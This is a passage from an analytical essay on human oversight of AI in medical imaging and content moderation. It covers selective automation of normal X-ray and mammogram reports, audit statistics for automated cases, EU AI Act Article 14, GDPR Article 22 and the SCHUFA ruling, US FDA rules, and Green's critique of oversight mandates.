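Chance or a difference between the patients could explain the seemingly worrying gap in the last row, because there were only 45 cancers in the two groups together and the radiologists had chosen which scans went into each group. Careless readers should also have recalled fewer women, but these readers recalled slightly more. The median reading time was 16 seconds for scans tagged normal and 30 seconds for scans with no prediction, which could reflect either a sensible use of time or a loss of care.

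A gain under one arrangement also does not carry over to another. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review, compares MASAI's 29% increase in detection with the results of two other prospective studies. Detection rose by 4% in one, where AI replaced one of two radiologists, and by 13.8% in the other, a Korean study where single readers had AI support. The review gives a pooled figure but advises against using it because the studies addressed different questions.

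### What clinicians want to see

In *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026) interviewed 10 AI experts and 11 radiologists in Thailand who used AI on chest X-rays every day. The radiologists most wanted a heatmap of suspicious areas and a confidence level for each finding. Many preferred an overlay they could switch on after forming their own impression of the image. They also asked for plain information about which findings the software gets right and wrong, and a quick way to report its errors.

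The interviews partly support both showing and withholding uncertain predictions. One participant wanted the software to hide ambiguous findings, such as possible tuberculosis in a patient whose history it doesn't have, or mark them clearly as uncertain. AI experts preferred a visible warning on borderline predictions. In Belgium, Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues (2026), in *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, quote a radiologist who complained that the software "will never say that it doesn't know".

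These are small samples, and what people want may not be what helps them. PRAIM's safety net and MASAI's marks both let radiologists look first, as they ask to, and both studies had good results. But physicians who recorded a first answer in the heart-sound study did no better when the AI was failing. Most of the Thai participants also believed that clinicians more often trust AI too little than too much, but the clinicians in the knee study were poor judges of their own reliance on it.

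### X-ray reports that no radiologist reads

Oxipit's ChestLink takes selective automation further than either mammography study. It looks for chest X-rays with no abnormal findings and, according to Sectra's product listing *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI*, reports and signs these off without a radiologist reading them. All other X-rays go to radiologists, so the software can't diagnose a patient by itself.

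A large public clinic in Lithuania uses Oxipit's system to read X-rays from occupational health checks. Oxipit reports that the system clears about 80% of them and that the examining physician can act on the result immediately. Payment rules still require a radiologist to sign every report, but the physician may already have made the decision that the signature is supposed to check. British law is stricter. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) explain in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* that radiation regulations require a human to sign the final report, which rules out autonomous reporting for now.

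Tests suggest that such software makes few serious errors, though more than the headline figures imply. Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, ran a different product at five British hospital sites for a year without letting it affect patients. It classified 12,422 of 63,083 X-rays as normal, and experts found 31 clinically significant misses. The published miss rate of 0.05% is a share of all the X-rays. Among those the software would have cleared, the rate is 0.25%, or one in 400. AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* describes a British test in which ChestLink cleared 9,821 X-rays and made 15 clinically significant errors, about one in 650.

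RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-Rays* describes a Danish study in which software could clear between a quarter and a half of the normal X-rays, depending on the threshold, with fewer critical misses than the radiologists' reports. But the software's mistakes were on average more serious for the patient. The lead researcher thinks this is because only radiologists consider the clinical situation.

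Autonomous reporting may come to breast screening next. Sectra's *VARA*, another product listing, reports that about half of Germany's screening programme uses Vara's software. Blake (2026), in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports*, reports that a European certificate of September 2026 permits the software to report normal mammograms without a radiologist. Such a certificate lets a company sell a product for that use, but it doesn't override national rules on who must read a scan.

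### Content moderation and the limits of appeals

Outside medicine, YouTube moved abruptly towards selective automation in March 2020, when the pandemic kept many of its reviewers away from work. Software began removing videos that a person would normally have checked first. YouTube reported that it removed 11.4 million videos in the second quarter of that year, nearly double the first-quarter total. It reversed half of the removals that users appealed, up from a quarter. The company had expected more mistakes and accepted them so that harmful videos would not stay online. It brought back more human review later that year.

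Appeals gave YouTube some information about its confident errors, although users appealed fewer than 3% of removals. Appeals work because people notice when their videos disappear. The EU's Digital Services Act relies on such complaints. It requires platforms to have qualified staff supervise decisions on them and forbids leaving those decisions to software alone. But if software wrongly clears a patient's X-ray, the patient has no reason to complain until symptoms appear, and no one appeals when a filter confidently leaves a harmful post online.

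### Random audits of automated cases

A hospital can measure errors that nobody sees by sending a random sample of the automated cases to radiologists, as Nash and colleagues suggest. If the software is wrong on a share p of these cases, the chance that a sample of n contains no errors is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If a system's error rate is 1%, the chance of finding no errors in 300 cases is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. A hospital that audits 300 cases and finds no errors can therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 1%. For other sample sizes, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases, so the limit for 3,000 audited cases without an error is about 0.1%.

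An audit of 300 is large enough to detect frequent errors but too small to detect rare ones reliably. In the 1,000-scan example, 5% of the software's 600 confident answers are wrong, and an audit of just 60 has a 95% chance of finding at least one error. The silent trial by Storey and colleagues had a rate of one significant miss in 400, and at that rate an audit of 300 would find no misses 47% of the time. In PRAIM, radiologists found one cancer in about 7,700 scans tagged normal. To show that its own rate was no higher, a hospital would have to audit about 23,000 scans and find no cancer, so for mammography it also has to rely on cancer registries and wait for interval cancers.

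A hospital that spreads 300 audits over a year checks 25 cases a month, and finding no errors in a month shows only that the current error rate is below about 11%, so a sudden failure after a change of scanner could go unnoticed for some time.

The auditors also make mistakes. If they recognize only 80% of the software's errors, finding none in an audit of 300 scans puts the upper limit on the error rate at 1.25% instead of 1%. They may recognize fewer if they know that the software has already called a scan normal, so a hospital should mix these scans into the ordinary worklist without a label. This would also keep radiologists seeing normal X-rays. Nash and colleagues worry that radiologists who see only abnormal ones will lose their sense of what normal looks like, and suggest giving them a random share of normal ones.

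An audit can correct only the cases in its sample. With 60 audited scans in the 1,000-scan example, perfect auditors would find about 3 of the 30 errors, and the other 27 would remain uncorrected unless the hospital raised the threshold and reread old scans. The audit gives the hospital an estimate of the error rate, and so grounds for taking those steps.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Most diagnostic imaging software counts as high-risk because an outside body has to assess it under medical device rules. The Act also lists credit scoring as a high-risk use, but not ordinary content moderation.

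The article does not apply yet. As the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the high-risk duties until December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring and hiring, and until August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed that these duties no longer apply directly to medical devices, which would leave oversight of them mainly to medical device law.

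Article 14(4) lists five things the people in charge of oversight must be able to do. The table compares these abilities with the three designs.

| People must be able to | Full display | Withholding | Selective automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's limits and monitor it for faults | They can compare every prediction with their own view | They can do this only for the predictions shown | They depend on audits and records for the automated cases |
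| (b) Remain aware of automation bias | Weak predictions can mislead them as well as strong ones | Strong predictions can mislead them, and so can a missing one | Nobody reviews the automated cases, so the risk lies in trusting the whole system |
| (c) Interpret the output correctly | They need to know what the confidence figure means | They also need to know what a missing prediction means | They need to know which cases never reach them |
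| (d) Disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation | They can, on every case | They can, on every case | They can only if someone reopens the case |
| (e) Interrupt the system safely | They go on reading without it | They go on reading without it | They must take over all the automated cases |

Item (d) is the hardest for selective automation to satisfy. The workflow that Nash and colleagues propose partly addresses this, because the physician who ordered an X-ray could ask a radiologist to review it, which would help when the result didn't fit the patient's symptoms.

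Item (e) is harder to meet than it looks because it depends on staffing. If the hospital in the 1,000-scan example switched off its software, its radiologists would have 1,000 scans to read instead of 400. If the hospital had cut staff to match the lighter workload, it would have a stop button it could not use in practice, which Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option. Changing the number of readers creates a milder form of the same problem. Returning to double reading in MASAI's AI group would have meant about 79% more readings.

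Item (b) requires that people be able to remain aware of automation bias, but it doesn't require evidence that they resist it. In the knee study, a warning was not enough to protect the clinicians from this bias.

Article 14 probably doesn't forbid selective automation. The oversight measures it requires must be proportionate to the risk and to the system's autonomy. It requires people to confirm individual results before anyone acts on them only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. That rule would have little purpose if a person had to check every output of every high-risk system, though no court has settled the point. A separate article requires the organization using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, so giving a reviewer only a few seconds per scan would be a problem under any of the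 three designs.

### GDPR Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Even these decisions can use health data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

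Selective automation is the design most likely to fall under this rule, because software alone decides the cases where its confidence is high. A report that wrongly rules out cancer plausibly has a significant effect on the patient. Nash and colleagues conclude that British hospitals would have to let patients opt out of autonomous reporting. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxes Britain's version of Article 22 for many decisions but keeps tight limits on those that use health data.

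Full display and withholding seem safer because a person makes every decision, but European data protection authorities have long held that a reviewer counts only if they have the authority and competence to change the outcome, which rules out a token reviewer. The EU's Court of Justice went further in a December 2023 judgment.

The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving her score, and she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave her only general information and argued that it produced scores while lenders made the decisions. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to a refusal. The Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, it reasoned,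 neither company would owe the applicant a proper explanation, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision and the lender would not know how the score was calculated.

The same reasoning could apply to a confidence figure on a radiologist's screen. If radiologists followed the software's answer in nearly every case, a patient could argue that the software had made the decision and the radiologist had only passed it on. No court has applied the judgment in this way, and a hospital differs from a lender that buys a score from another company. But the judgment is awkward for designers, because the more accurate a model is, the more often people are right to follow it, and the more its predictions resemble automated decisions. If the model instead withholds its prediction and defers some cases to a person, at least those cases are clearly human decisions.

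A hospital could respond by keeping records of how often people disagree with the software and what happens when they do.

### US rules for clinical software

American law turns on whether a clinician can check the software's reasoning. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that supports clinical decisions is exempt from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions:

1. It doesn't analyze medical images or signals.
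2. It works with ordinary medical information about a patient, or with sources such as guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

The fourth condition resembles a test of oversight, and a bare confidence figure would probably fail it, because a physician can't learn the reasons for a recommendation from "92%". The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relaxed its guidance on these rules in January 2026. It no longer intends to enforce device requirements against software that offers a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other conditions.

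Software that reads scans doesn't qualify for the exemption, so it needs the FDA's permission. The amount of human involvement the agency requires depends on the type of product. Under the agency's regulation for triage software, which alerts clinicians to urgent scans, the software can't remove cases from the reading queue, so products in this category can't clear normal scans. But in 2018 the agency authorized a fully automated product, IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the eye for a complication of diabetes and gives a result without a specialist interpreting the image. If the quality of the photographs is too poor, the software gives no result.

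### Green's objection

Rules that require human oversight may do harm by making flawed systems look acceptable. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 such policies. Green argues that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them, which fits the evidence on pilots and physicians who miss failures. If so, the policies give false reassurance. An agency can adopt a doubtful algorithm, point to the official who reviews its output, and let that official take the blame when the algorithm goes wrong.

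Green argues that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to justify the choice and present evidence that the proposed oversight works, and that the public should be able to review and reject the plan.

Defenders of the AI Act can reply that it doesn't depend on Article 14 alone. Companies must also manage risks, test accuracy, keep logs and monitor their products after sale, so adding a human reviewer isn't enough to make a bad system lawful. This only partly answers the charge of legitimizing flawed systems, because companies assess their own compliance for most of the listed high-risk uses, and the public has no say.

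The conditions proposed by Sterz and colleagues suggest making the oversight requirement stricter instead of abandoning it. If oversight counts only when the reviewer has real power, knowledge and attention, an agency can't satisfy the law by seating someone in front of a screen. The word "effectively" in Article 14 points in this direction, but the article sets no measurable standard, such as a minimum share of planted errors that reviewers must catch.

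Human oversight may also serve purposes other than catching errors. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists several, including taking responsibility and protecting the dignity of the person affected. A patient in the study by Koshmanova and colleagues said, "There has to be a physician behind it." But this reply also strengthens Green's objection, because patients may assume that a physician who takes responsibility for the software's errors can also detect them. Physicians in the same study were uneasy about being liable for a system they could neither modify nor audit.

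The MASAI trial comes closer than any of the legal texts to what Green asks for, because it tested the software and the radiologists using it together and published the results. The 16 radiologists were mostly experienced and worked at a single center, so a hospital with less experienced staff would need its own evidence.
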